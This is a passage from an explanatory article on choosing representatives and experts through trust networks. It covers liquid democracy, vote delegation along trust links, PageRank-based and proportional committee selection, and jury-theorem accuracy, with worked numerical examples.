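# Choosing representatives and experts from social networks for national decisions

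## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

Democracies normally choose their decision-makers by election. Some proposals would replace or supplement elections with a trust network, a set of people connected by directed links, each showing that one person trusts another to judge or vote for them. An algorithm uses these links to determine who should deliberate, who counts as an expert, and whose votes also count for people who don't take part. Most of what researchers know about such systems comes from simulations, small experiments, party platforms and online organisations, so claims about how they would work for a whole nation rest largely on argument.

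A citizen who tried to learn everything about every public question would have time for little else, as Green-Armytage (2014) points out in *Direct Voting and Proxy Voting*, and millions of citizens would be duplicating the same work. If everybody votes without studying, the results become close to random, or easy for a publicity campaign to sway. If only a few people vote, some groups are under-represented. So a few people have to represent everyone else. Rodriguez and Steinbock, in *Societal-Scale Decision Making Using Social Networks*, note that the United States had 293 million residents and 535 members of Congress in 2004, or about one member per 547,000 people. They compare this to lossy compression of a computer file, where a direct democracy loses nothing and a single autocrat loses nearly everything.

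The comparison is a little misleading. A random sample of 535 people would estimate the average opinion of 293 million people about as well as that of 3 million, because sampling error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. How the few are selected matters more than the ratio. Neither elected members nor the people who vote on an open online platform are a random sample.

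### Three tasks for a network

A designer can use a trust network for three different jobs, and distinguishing them makes much of the literature easier to follow.

One approach is to weight the votes of the people who turn up. Suppose anyone may vote on a bill and most citizens don't. If a voter closely resembles ten absent citizens, that voter's ballot can carry extra weight on their behalf. *Revisiting the Age of Enlightenment from a Collective Decision Making Systems Perspective* (Rodriguez and Watkins, 2009) explains its algorithm, dynamically distributed democracy, this way. Nobody selects a parliament, and the set of decision-makers can change with every vote.

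Another approach is to choose a body of fixed size, say a council of ten. *Proportional Selection in Networks* (Papasotiropoulos, Skibski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network with three tightly knit groups that hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the people. A proportional method would seat the five most influential members of the largest group, three from the next and two from the smallest. Choosing the ten most influential people overall could leave a group with no seat.

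The remaining task is to find people who know a subject. A good stand-in has ordinary opinions, meaning ones that match those of the people represented, while a good expert on drug licensing is unusual almost by definition, so the same set of links can work for one purpose and fail for the other. A high score in a network can show that someone knows a subject only if the people who made the links were judging knowledge.

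### Where the links come from

It therefore matters where the links come from. The most direct way is for citizens to declare them by naming the people they trust. Rodriguez and Watkins imagine citizens linking to a close friend, a relative or a public figure and labelling each link by subject, so that a person can trust someone on education but not on health care. Citizens can withdraw a link at any time.

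Software can also infer links from observed contact, such as who cites, follows or replies to whom. This takes no effort from citizens and covers people who would never fill in a form. But people reply to opponents as well as allies, and someone who follows a politician's posts has not asked the politician to vote on their behalf. Unlike a declared link, which can itself be an authorisation, a record of contact is at best evidence about whom somebody might have authorised.

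The third source is similarity of opinion. Rodriguez and Steinbock give each person in their simulation an opinion between 0 and 1 and set the trust between two people at 1 minus the difference of their opinions. They call this an oversimplification, since real trust is often one-sided and can rest on expertise. This assumption also favours their method, because a network whose links already encode agreement will be good at finding people who agree. Papasotiropoulos and colleagues note that their selection method could also use similarity measures, link prediction or a custom machine-learning model instead of scores computed from the links. Citizens would find such links much harder to check or contest than links they had made themselves.

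### Chains, cycles and centrality

Mathematicians call a network with one-way links a directed graph. If Ana trusts Ben and Ben trusts Cara, the links form a chain from Ana to Cara. If Cara also trusts Ana, the links form a cycle. A centrality measure scores each person's importance using only the links. The simplest one counts the incoming links each person has, and it ignores whether anyone trusts the people those links come from.

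PageRank, the measure that Google made famous by ranking web pages with it, takes that support into account. Picture a walker who starts at a randomly chosen person. At each step the walker continues with probability α, picking one of that person's outgoing links with equal chances, and otherwise stops. The walk also ends at anybody who has no outgoing link. A person's PageRank is proportional to the expected number of visits. Papasotiropoulos and colleagues write it as

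$$PR(v)=\sum_{(u_1,\dots,u_t,v)}\frac{\alpha^{t}}{\deg^+(u_1)\cdots\deg^+(u_t)}$$

The sum runs over every walk that ends at person *v*. Each walk has *t* steps, and deg⁺(*u*) is the number of outgoing links from person *u*, so somebody who trusts four people gives each a quarter of their support. The zero-step walk, which is just *v*, contributes 1. The damping factor α, which many papers call the "decay factor", lies between 0 and 1, and each step multiplies support by α.

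Three people are enough to see how it works. The table gives Cara's score under three arrangements of links.

| Links | Cara's score | α = 0.5 | α = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana → Cara, Ben → Cara | 1 + 2α | 2.00 | 2.70 |
| Ana → Ben → Cara | 1 + α + α² | 1.75 | 2.57 |
| Ana → Ben, Ana → Cara, Ben → Cara | 1 + 1.5α + 0.5α² | 1.88 | 2.64 |

Direct support counts for more than indirect support, but the gap closes as α approaches 1, where Cara scores 3 in every row. The choice of α is therefore as much political as technical, because it determines how much a friend of a friend counts.

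*Power in Liquid Democracy* (Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues, 2026) defines α for a voting system as the probability that a person leaves a decision to their delegate instead of voting. The first two rows of the table then give the number of votes Cara can expect to hold. The paper also shows that PageRank overcounts when links form a cycle. Suppose Ana and Ben trust only each other. The walker moves back and forth between them, and PageRank counts every visit, so each of them scores 1/(1 − α), or 6.67 at α = 0.85, though there are only two people. A related measure, Random Walk Decay, counts only the first visit and gives each of them 1.85. The two measures agree when there are no cycles and each person has at most one outgoing link.

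### Liquid democracy

Liquid democracy is the best-studied use of trust links in voting. Each person may vote directly on an issue or delegate, meaning give their vote to someone else. A delegate may also pass on the votes they received along with their own, which is called transitive delegation. *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* (Brill, Delemazure and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which A delegates to B and B delegates to C, so C votes with a weight of 3. C is the casting voter, the person at the end of the chain who votes. The standard version has no damping, so a vote delegated nine times counts as much as one delegated once. Brill and colleagues note that how far trust carries along such a chain is debatable.

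Votes can also get lost. If a chain of delegations ends with someone who abstains, all the votes delegated to that person are lost, and the same happens when people delegate in a circle and none of them votes. How often this matters depends on the design. In LiquidFeedback, open-source software for making decisions in parties and other organisations, a delegation is a standing default that the system suspends whenever the person who delegated votes directly. *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (Grossi and Nitsche, 2026) points out that a cycle then resolves as soon as any member votes, because that member also casts the others' votes. The paper even calls cycles beneficial because they insure against forgetting to vote. Nitsche is one of LiquidFeedback's developers, but the reasoning holds for any system with standing delegations.

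The parts of the idea were developed over more than a century. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, wanted to stop votes going to waste in districts with several seats. In *The Principles of Parliamentary Representation* (1884), he proposed that each elector vote for one candidate, and that the vote become the candidate's "absolute property", to use, transfer or leave idle. The book gives the example of a five-seat district where 10,001 votes win a seat. Three candidates of one party hold 15,000, 8,001 and 7,500 votes. Only the first has enough votes alone, but if they "club" their votes they have 30,501, enough to seat all three. Under this proposal, only candidates could transfer votes, and citizens had no vote on issues.

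In 1967 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed giving citizens that vote. A representative would cast one vote in the legislature for each person who chose them, and anyone could choose themselves and vote "by wire" while watching a broadcast of the proceedings. Green-Armytage adds that a representative's pay and speaking time would rise with the number of votes they held. Behrens (2017), in *The Origins of Liquid Democracy*, observes that the scheme did not let citizens choose different delegates for different subjects or take a vote back immediately.

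Two years later, Miller (1969) proposed in *A program for direct and proxy voting in the legislative process* that voters use a home computer console to vote on major issues and leave minor ones to a proxy, whom they could dismiss from one day, or even one hour, to the next. Miller thought this would free representatives to change their minds, since those who lost old supporters could gain new ones. The economist Martin Shubik replied in 1970 that something like it would probably exist within ten to twenty years. Shubik worried about how quickly decisions would be made, and proposed holding every referendum twice, at least six weeks apart.

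Neither Tullock nor Miller proposed letting delegates pass on the votes they received. Behrens, another of LiquidFeedback's developers, credits that idea to the computer scientist Bryan Ford, around 2002, but says others may have had it too. The term "liquid democracy" took on its present meaning around 2009, according to *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, a survey of the mathematical literature by Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos.

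### Two standards of a good decision

The same survey divides models of delegation into those meant to honour people's preferences and those meant to find the true answer to a question. Results under one standard are little guide to the other, so mixing them can seriously mislead readers.

Under the preference standard, a decision is good if it matches what everyone would have chosen. Rodriguez and Watkins take this standard from Thomas Paine, who wrote in 1776 that representatives should act as the whole body of citizens would if it were present. Rodriguez and Steinbock measure error as the gap between the average opinion of the whole population and that of the representatives. Green-Armytage uses a more demanding version, which compares the decision with what citizens would have chosen if they had been fully informed. This version gives some weight to expertise, because a well-informed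 delegate with similar values may express a citizen's wishes better than the citizen's own guess would.

Another argument for plain voting is procedural and doesn't depend on the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives Kenneth May's theorem of 1952: between two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively when someone changes sides. Unequal voting weights violate the equal treatment of voters. Supporters of liquid democracy can answer that each delegate's weight is the sum of equal votes that people chose to give and can take back. That defense doesn't apply to weights that an algorithm infers from contact data, because voters didn't give them.

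For decisions with a correct answer the classic result is the Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785. Condorcet supposed that each voter has the same competence, meaning the same probability *p* of picking the correct option out of two, that *p* is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of each other. The majority is then more reliable than any single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number *n* of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

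$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, in a group of 11 about 75%, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and in a group of 101 it is right about 2% of the time.

Independence is the weak point, because voters read the same newspapers and rely on the same evidence. They therefore tend to be wrong together, even if the ballot is secret and nobody influences anybody. Suppose that on four questions out of five the evidence is good and each voter is right 70% of the time, while on the fifth the evidence is misleading and each voter is right only 20% of the time. Average competence is still 60%, but the majority of 101 voters is now right on about 80% of questions, and adding a million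 more voters would not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) accordingly rejects the claim that very large groups are infallible as untenable, and defends the more modest claim that larger groups tend to do better than smaller ones.

Delegation reduces that advantage of size. If 101 people hand their votes in roughly equal shares to three delegates, the outcome depends on only three judgements. If each person is right 60% of the time, the group's chance of being right drops from 98% to 65%. Each delegate would have to be right about 92% of the time to bring it back to 98%.

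## Passing the votes of absent citizens along trust links

Dynamically distributed democracy uses the ballots of the people who vote to estimate what the whole population would have decided. Citizens set up their trust links in advance. When a vote comes up, software passes the votes of those who don't cast a ballot along these links. Citizens don't have to delegate separately on each bill, which saves effort but raises a question of consent.

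### The method, with four people

Each citizen starts with one vote, so the method relies on nobody having two accounts. In every round, participants keep their votes, while absent citizens divide all of theirs among the people they trust, in proportion to the strength of each link. The rounds continue until almost every vote has reached a participant. Each participant's ballot then counts for the number of votes they have collected. The decision is the weighted average of the participants' opinions or, on a yes-or-no question, the weighted majority.

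Rodriguez and Steinbock illustrate this with four people whose opinions lie on a scale from 0 to 1. A and B are absent, and C and D vote. A trusts only B, and B gives a quarter of their trust to C and three quarters to D.

| | A (absent) | B (absent) | C (votes) | D (votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Votes at the start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
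| After round 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

In the first round B's own vote goes to C and D, and A's vote moves to B. In the second round B passes A's vote on in the same proportions. The weighted decision is

$$\frac{1.5\times 0.5+2.5\times 0.9}{4}=0.75$$

The average opinion of all four people is also 0.75, so the method makes no error here. Counting C and D equally would give 0.70, an error of 0.05.

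If B votes after all, nobody needs to change a link. A's vote stops at B, who now has a weight of 2, and the result is again 0.75. According to Rodriguez in *Advances towards a General-Purpose Societal-Scale Human-Collective Problem-Solving Engine*, the main benefit of letting votes travel several steps is that citizens can name people without knowing whether those people will vote.

The example's result is exact because B's opinion is 0.8, which equals a quarter of 0.5 plus three quarters of 0.9. In general, the weighted average is exact whenever every vote arrives and every absent citizen's opinion equals the average opinion of the people they link to, weighted by link strength.

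Real links would rarely satisfy that condition, and the simulated links don't either. The simulations set trust to 1 minus the difference of opinions, which would make B's trust 0.7 in C and 0.9 in D. Scaled to add up to 1, these become about 0.44 and 0.56, instead of 0.25 and 0.75. C would end with 1.875 votes and D with 2.125, and the decision would be 0.7125. That is better than 0.70, but three quarters of the original error remains.

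### A formula for the weights

The same weights follow from an absorbing random walk, which is like the one behind PageRank but has no damping and stops only at a participant. The walk starts at an absent citizen and at each step follows one of the current person's links, with a probability equal to that link's share of the person's trust. The chance that the walk ends at C is the fraction of the citizen's vote that C receives.

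Let *W* be a table in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the share of *i*'s vote that goes to *j*. Take the rows of the absent citizens and split them in two. *Q* holds the shares they pass to one another, and *R* the shares they pass directly to participants. Then

$$F=R+QR+Q^2R+\cdots=(I-Q)^{-1}R,\qquad w_j=1+\sum_{i\ \text{absent}}F_{ij}$$

*R* covers the votes that arrive in one step, *QR* those that take two steps, and so on. *I* is the identity matrix, *F*ᵢⱼ is the fraction of absent citizen *i*'s vote that ends with participant *j*, and *w*ⱼ is *j*'s final weight. In the four-person example,

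$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad R=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix},\quad F=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.75\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of *F* add up to 0.5 and 1.5, and adding C's and D's own votes gives 1.5 and 2.5. Later work on liquid democracy arrived at the same mathematics. *Anonymous and Copy-Robust Delegations for Liquid Democracy* (2023) describes a "random walk rule", an idea credited to Vincent Conitzer, that divides delegated votes among casting voters in proportion to the probability that the walk ends at each one.

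Anyone who programs the method from the 2009 article should not copy its code. Rodriguez and Watkins describe the steps correctly in words, but the printed program sets all votes to zero at the start, so it has nothing to move and never finishes. It also multiplies by *W* where it should multiply by the transpose, in which rows and columns change places. That second mistake sends votes backwards along the links. Even with a correct start, C and D would end with one vote each in the four-person example, and the votes of A and B would vanish. The article's published curves cannot have come from this program, so the fault probably lies in the write-up. A version that conserves votes is:

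```
held   = 1 for every citizen
weight = 0 for every citizen
repeat:
    add each participant's held votes to their weight
    set each participant's held votes to 0
    held = transpose(W) × held
until the total held is close to 0 or stops falling
```

After every round, the weights and the held votes add up to the number of citizens, as long as each absent citizen has at least one link. If an absent citizen has no links, software has to count their vote as lost.

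### Votes that never arrive

The last line of the program handles loops. If Ana and Ben are both absent and trust only each other, their votes never reach a participant. The formula also fails, because *I* − *Q* then has no inverse. A program that runs until nearly all votes have arrived, as the 2009 one does, would never stop.

A single weak link out of the loop is enough to release the trapped votes. If Ben gives 90% of his trust to Ana and 10% to Cara, who votes, a tenth of the votes still in the loop passes to Cara on each circuit. After 22 circuits she has received about 90% of them, and in the end she holds both votes in full. Ben's 10% trust in Cara therefore has the same effect as complete trust would have had, and Cara receives Ana's vote even though Ana never expressed any trust in her.

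Votes are lost only in closed groups, where nobody votes or links to an outsider. In *Generalizing Liquid Democracy to multi-agent delegation*, Bersetche (2022) adds an artificial member who collects every vote that can't reach a voter, and proves that the weights then always add up to the number of people. The model also lets citizens keep part of their vote and delegate the rest. One variant sends a small fraction of each vote to the artificial member at every step, which works like the damping factor. With a loss of 1% per step, a chain of ten links loses about 10% of the vote. Bersetche accepts this loss because it guarantees a stable arrangement of delegations, one that nobody would gain by changing alone. Such an arrangement may not exist otherwise.

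How much loops matter in practice depends on which citizens are absent at the same time. In *Cycles in Liquid Democracy*, Brill, Colley and colleagues (2026) study standing delegations like those in LiquidFeedback. In their example, A, B and C delegate in a circle, D and E delegate to each other, and F delegates to nobody. If only A and F vote, A has a weight of 3, F has a weight of 1, and the votes of D and E are lost because neither of them votes.

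In the example, A, B and C also have voting probabilities of 80%, 30% and 20%, and D and E have 30% and 10%. All three members of the first circle are absent only about 11% of the time. Even the loop between D and E saves votes, because both are absent 63% of the time, whereas without delegation D's vote would go unused 70% of the time and E's 90%. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, people who want nearby opinions to represent them will form such loops whenever their choices settle.

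That result assumes that people stay away independently. The members of a community that distrusts the state might link only to each other and all stay away, and then all their votes would be lost. Such closed groups are rarer when each person has several trust links, but those that remain are likely to be the most isolated communities. If the software then divides by the number of votes that arrived, the result won't show that any are missing.

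### What the simulations tested

Rodriguez and Steinbock ran their simulation on networks of 100 people with opinions drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They varied the number of participants from 100 down to 4, and compared the participants' weighted and unweighted averages with the average of all 100 people. Weighting greatly reduced the error, especially when few people took part, and three links per person worked best.

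The 2009 simulation used 1,000 generated networks of 100 citizens each, though an earlier draft gives 1,000 citizens per network. In these networks, a few people attract many links, as in real social networks, and people with similar opinions are more likely to link to each other. Each citizen took part with a probability equal to the chosen turnout. Rodriguez and Watkins measured the error in the average and how often a yes-or-no vote had the same result as if everyone had voted. Weighting the votes improved both measures.

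These results show that the calculation works when the links reflect how closely people agree on the question being decided. Both simulations met this condition because they based trust on similarity of opinion about that question. A real citizen may trust a neighbour for her honesty without knowing what she thinks of a pensions bill. Labelling links by subject would help somewhat, but people who agree about education in general can still disagree about a particular school reform.

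The even spread of opinions also makes it easy to do well on the first measure. Among 100 people with opinions drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the average is nearly always close to 0.5. A rule that always answered 0.5 would miss by only about 0.02, while the unweighted average of four random participants misses by about 0.11. Any method that pulls the result towards the middle will look good, even if it represents nobody in particular. Passing votes along links can do this, since citizens with extreme opinions mostly link to people less extreme than themselves. The pulls from both ends cancel out when opinions are spread evenly, but they may not in a lopsided population. The yes-or-no measure is a harder test, because always answering 0.5 doesn't pick a side.

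One finding is hard to explain. Rodriguez also simulated 1,000 people and tried a version in which each absent citizen gives their whole vote to the participant with the closest opinion. It did no better than having no network at all. Yet if opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, simple algebra gives the error of that version exactly:

$$\text{error}=\tfrac12\left[s_1^2-(1-s_m)^2\right]$$

Here *s*₁ is the lowest opinion among the *m* participants and *s*ₘ the highest. With ten random participants, the typical error is about 0.02, compared with 0.09 without weighting. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (Cohensius, Manor and colleagues, 2016) likewise finds that giving votes to the nearest participant improves the average in expectation when participants are a random sample. Rodriguez calls the result interesting but doesn't explain it, and it is safer to rely on the theory here.

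### The benchmark of a random sample

The abstract of the 2004 paper claims that the likelihood of unrepresentative decisions rises exponentially as a population grows relative to its representatives. The simulation could not have shown this, because the population stayed at 100 and only the number of participants changed. Another version more accurately describes the finding as a rise in error when the number of representatives falls.

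Sampling theory contradicts the claim for representatives chosen at random. If *m* people are drawn from a population of *n* whose opinions have standard deviation *σ*, the typical gap between their average and the population's, which statisticians call the standard error, is

$$\text{SE}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac1m-\frac1n}$$

Opinions spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.289. For a body the size of the United States Congress this gives:

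| Population | Standard error with 535 random representatives |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0085 |
| 10,000 | 0.0121 |
| 1 million | 0.0125 |
| 293 million | 0.0125 |

Reducing the number of representatives does increase the error, though not exponentially. Halving it raises the error by about 41%.

If a country is split 51 to 49 on a yes-or-no question, a random body of 535 would side with the minority about 32% of the time. With a split of 55 to 45, that falls to about 1%. But a wrong decision on a close question disappoints only slightly more people than the right one. To account for this, Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2020), in *Representative Committees of Peers*, add up all the disagreements between citizens and decisions and compare the total with the total under a referendum on every issue. In the worst case, letting one random person decide nearly doubles the total, and a majority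 vote of three random people raises it by about 32%. For a committee of *k*, the increase is at most 3.64/√*k*, or about 16% for 535 members, however many citizens there are.

This is a demanding benchmark for a trust network, because a country that could get 535 randomly chosen citizens to serve would already be within about 0.0125 of the average opinion without collecting any links. A network has more to offer when people decide for themselves whether to take part, which is the usual case. *Strategic Proxy Voting on the Line* (2023) observes that small, unrepresentative groups of active voters make most such decisions.

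But neither simulation tested this case. Participants in each of the 2009 networks were chosen at random, so lower turnout did not make the voters more one-sided on average. Rodriguez and Steinbock nevertheless conclude that nearly any subset of the population could stand in for the whole.

A simple example shows the limits of that claim. Suppose opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and only people above 0.5 vote. The unweighted average of their opinions is 0.75, while the true average is 0.5. A network can at best bring the result down to 0.625, by giving every absent citizen's vote to someone at about 0.5, the lowest opinion among the voters. This halves the error, but a larger turnout from the same side would not reduce it further. It also requires half of all votes to go to one person, or a handful of people, at the edge of the group. On a yes-or-no question where people above 0.5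 vote yes, the result would be a unanimous yes in an evenly divided country.

Taking the median instead of the average would help. The median is the opinion with half of the votes on either side. Cohensius and colleagues prove that if every absent citizen's vote goes to the participant with the closest opinion, the weighted median is always the opinion of the participant closest to the median of the whole population. The weighted median is therefore never further from the population median than the unweighted one, whoever takes part. In the example above, it gives the right answer of about 0.5. With random participants and a symmetric spread of opinions, having ten times as many participants cuts the expected squared error to about a hundredth with weighting, compared with a tenth without it.

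All of this assumes that one number describes a person's politics. Rodriguez and Watkins acknowledge that real opinions may need several dimensions, in which case weighting can do harm. Meir and colleagues study a random committee in which each member's vote is weighted by the number of citizens whose opinions are closer to that member's than to any other member's. On a single issue, this weighting reduces the worst-case increase in disagreement for a committee of three from 32% to about 4%. The weighted committee then makes the wrong decision only if it contains nobody from the majority side.

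With many issues, the advantage can reverse. Suppose the members of one group agree on everything, while the members of a second group all differ and each is closer to the united group than to anyone else in their own. If even one member of the united group gets onto the committee, everyone outside the committee gives their vote to that group, and it decides every issue. Meir and colleagues construct a case in which disagreement is at least 12.5% above the minimum however large the committee is, while 1,000 random members with equal votes are guaranteed to do better than that. This is a worst case, and real opinions are more orderly, but a disciplined faction could still gain the votes of people who agree with it only a little more than they agree with each other.

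### Smartocracy

The researchers who ran these simulations also built a working system. *Smartocracy* (Rodriguez, Steinbock and colleagues, 2007) describes the software, which records two networks. In the trust network people link to those they trust to make good decisions, and in the decision network they link to the solutions they vote for. Because the networks are separate, the software can process the same choices in several ways. It can ignore the trust links and count everyone equally, or use them to give some people's votes more weight.

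The choice of method can decide the outcome. If C and D from the earlier example voted for different solutions, the vote would be tied if trust were ignored, but D's solution would win by 2.5 to 1.5 if trust were used. Rodriguez and colleagues see this flexibility as useful because different decisions call for different methods. A national system would need to fix the method before anyone voted, or whoever ran the software could pick the method that gave the result they preferred.

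The group used Smartocracy for two real decisions, both about the design of the system itself. This is better evidence than generated networks in one respect, because people made the links. But two decisions are very few, and questions about software design have no agreed right answer to check the weighting against. The links also meant something different from those in the simulations. They showed whom people trusted to make good decisions, which is a judgement of ability, and a person may well trust the judgement of someone whose opinions they don't share.

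## Choosing a representative body of fixed size from the network

Dynamically distributed democracy lets anybody vote and adjusts the weights afterwards. A council or parliament has a fixed number of seats, *k*, so an algorithm has to leave nearly everybody out. The simplest rule ranks people by PageRank and seats the top *k*.

Boldi, Bonchi and colleagues (2011) proposed a rule of this kind in *Viscous Democracy for Social Networks*. They start from Facebook's 2009 vote on its terms of use, in which about 600,000 of some 200 million active users took part. In their system, each member names one contact or themselves, and support passes along the chains, shrinking by the damping factor at each step. The resulting scores can be used to weight the votes on a motion or to pick a committee. If a member names nobody, the software treats all of that member's contacts as equally likely choices and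 averages the results. Papasotiropoulos and colleagues call the committee version TopRank.

A committee of the highest scorers can be badly unrepresentative. Suppose 100 voters fall into groups of 40, 30 and 30, each group has ten candidates, and every voter trusts all ten candidates of their own group equally. With α = 0.85, each candidate of the largest group scores 1 + 0.85 × 40/10 = 4.40, and every other candidate scores 1 + 0.85 × 30/10 = 3.55. If there are ten seats, TopRank gives them all to the largest group, and the other 60 voters get no representative from their own groups. The result would be the same with groups of 34, 33 and 33.

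### Buying seats with equal budgets

Papasotiropoulos and colleagues fix this by treating the network as an election. PageRank adds up all of a walker's visits to a person, wherever the walker started, while their method, MesRank, counts the visits separately for each starting point. Person *u*'s support for person *v*, written μ(*u*, *v*), is the expected number of visits to *v* by a walk that starts from *u*.

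Seats then go on sale under a voting rule called the Method of Equal Shares. Each seat costs 1, and each of the *n* people gets a budget of *k*/*n*, so the whole population has just enough money for *k* seats. In every round the rule looks for the candidate whose supporters can raise the price most cheaply. "Cheaply" refers to ρ, the price per unit of support. Each supporter pays ρ times their support for the candidate, or all the money they have left if that is less. A candidate's ρ is the smallest number for which

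$$\sum_{u}\min\bigl(b_u,\ \rho\,\mu(u,v)\bigr)=1$$

where *b*ᵤ is the money that *u* still has. The candidate with the lowest ρ gets the seat, the supporters pay, and the next round begins.

In the example with 100 voters, each voter starts with 0.1, ignoring the candidates' own money. The group of 40 voters pays 0.025 each per seat, so it gets four seats. The two groups of 30 pay 0.033 each per seat, so they get three seats each.

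In a smaller example of the walks, six people have to fill three seats, so each gets 0.5. Ana, Ben and Cara each trust the other two, Dan trusts those three equally, and Eve and Finn trust only each other. The example uses α = 0.5 to keep the numbers simple. The table shows each person's support for three of the candidates.

| Walk starts from | Visits to Ana | Visits to Ben | Visits to Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
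| Ana | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Cara | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Dan | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Eve | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Finn | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Total (PageRank) | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.00 |

Cara has the same total as Ana and Ben, Finn has the same as Eve, and Dan has 1. TopRank therefore seats Ana, Ben and Cara, and no one represents Eve and Finn.

Under MesRank, Ana, Ben and Cara tie for the first seat with ρ = 0.44, and Ana wins the alphabetical tie-break. She pays her full 0.5, Ben and Cara pay about 0.18 each, and Dan pays 0.15. Ben's remaining supporters now have less money, which raises his ρ to 1.06. Eve's ρ is 0.75, so she gets the second seat, and Ben gets the third.

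| Money left | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dan | Eve | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After Ana's seat | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After Eve's seat | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| After Ben's seat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ana pays for half of her own seat here because the population is so small. With 535 seats and 293 million people, each person's budget would be about two millionths of a seat. The money doesn't always divide as neatly as in this example, so the rule can stop with seats unfilled. It then needs a further procedure to fill them.

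### What the guarantee covers

Papasotiropoulos and colleagues prove that MesRank protects cohesive groups. If a group has at least ℓ × *n*/*k* people, enough to deserve ℓ seats, and there are at least ℓ people whom every member can reach by following links, then at least ℓ seats go to people whom somebody in the group can reach. So a separate community in which everyone trusts everyone gets its share of the seats, rounded down. TopRank can give such a community fewer seats than this.

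The guarantee is weaker than it sounds for a national network, because it ignores how long a chain is and how little support survives it. If everybody can reach everybody else through some chain of links, as most people can in a well-connected friendship network, then any *k* people satisfy the condition, including the ones TopRank would choose. The proof is useful where communities are cut off from each other, but elsewhere the evidence for MesRank comes from experiments.

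The experiments also used Katz centrality, which resembles PageRank except that people pass on their full support along every link instead of splitting it. Somebody who names a hundred people therefore gives a hundred times as much direct support as somebody who names one. The Method of Equal Shares removes most of that advantage by giving everyone an equal budget, so it should make a bigger difference with Katz than with PageRank, and it did. A third set of rules used a variant of the method called Bounded Overspending, which works better when support varies widely between candidates.

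One test used 115 American college football teams, linked if they had played each other in the 2000 season. Apart from a few independents, the teams belong to 11 conferences, and 64% of games were between teams in the same conference. To fill eight places, the top-*k* rule with Katz scores selected three teams from each of two conferences and covered only four conferences. The version with equal budgets selected at most one team from any conference.

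Another test used 1,490 political blogs from the 2004 presidential campaign, about half liberal and half conservative. The researchers randomly deleted blogs from one side to create a minority, then selected ten of the remaining blogs. Katz scores with Bounded Overspending tracked the minority's true share closely, while Katz scores with the top-*k* rule left the minority out completely even when it was only moderately small. The improvement was much smaller with PageRank. When the minority was small, both TopRank and MesRank under-represented it badly, and a random draw was the most proportional method, but the blogs it picked had far less influence.

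Results are similar on two larger datasets. One is a network of Facebook pages of politicians, government bodies, companies and television shows, linked by mutual likes. The other, CiteSeer, is a network of academic articles. The table compares the mix of categories among 50 selected pages or articles with the mix in the whole network. A score of 0 is a perfect match, and half the score is the share of seats that would have to change category to bring the score to 0.

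| Network | Score used | Top *k* | Equal Shares | Bounded Overspending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages | PageRank | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Facebook pages | Katz | 1.35 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| CiteSeer | PageRank | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| CiteSeer | Katz | 1.23 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

MesRank did worse than TopRank on CiteSeer and with 10 and 20 seats. Bounded Overspending won in all but one comparison, so it is probably the right starting point for anyone building such a system.

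In simulations with artificial voters, PageRank tended to select people on the fringes. The voters were points on a plane, most of them linked to their neighbours. Papasotiropoulos and colleagues explain that people in thinly populated regions have fewer outgoing links, so each of their links carries more support. They call this bias towards the fringes very undesirable in an election. When the simulated voters preferred more competent candidates, however, the methods did select competent people.

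The people in these tests were not choosing representatives. Scale is also a problem because the published running time grows with the square of the population. A country of 293 million has nearly 10¹⁷ pairs of people, so a national version would need an approximation.

Another option is to score whole committees instead of filling seats one at a time. *A Unified Framework for Extending Centrality Measures to Groups* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2026) sets out four ways to do this. Its example places three shops on a street of nine buildings, numbered 1 to 9. If residents care equally about the distance to all three shops, the best sites are 4, 5 and 6. If they care only about the nearest shop, the best are 2, 5 and 8. The proportional version gives weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 to the nearest, second-nearest and farthest shops, and chooses 3, 5 and 7. In the paper's experiments, this version could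 give one of four seats to a community with a quarter of the members. Choosing the best committee therefore requires first deciding what citizens want from their second and third representatives.

### A slate from a delegation network

A drawback of MesRank is that it can give seats to people who represent only themselves when each person names a single delegate. Suppose twelve people form a chain in which each delegates to the next, and there are three seats. If damping is negligible, both TopRank and MesRank choose the last three people. But once person 10 has a seat, the first ten people's votes can stop there, which leaves persons 11 and 12 with only their own votes.

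Grossi and colleagues propose a rule that avoids this, called MaxMinAbsorb. It assumes that people with a seat vote for themselves and pass nothing on, so it deletes their outgoing links before counting support. It then judges a slate by its least-supported member, and chooses the slate *S* for which that member has the most support:

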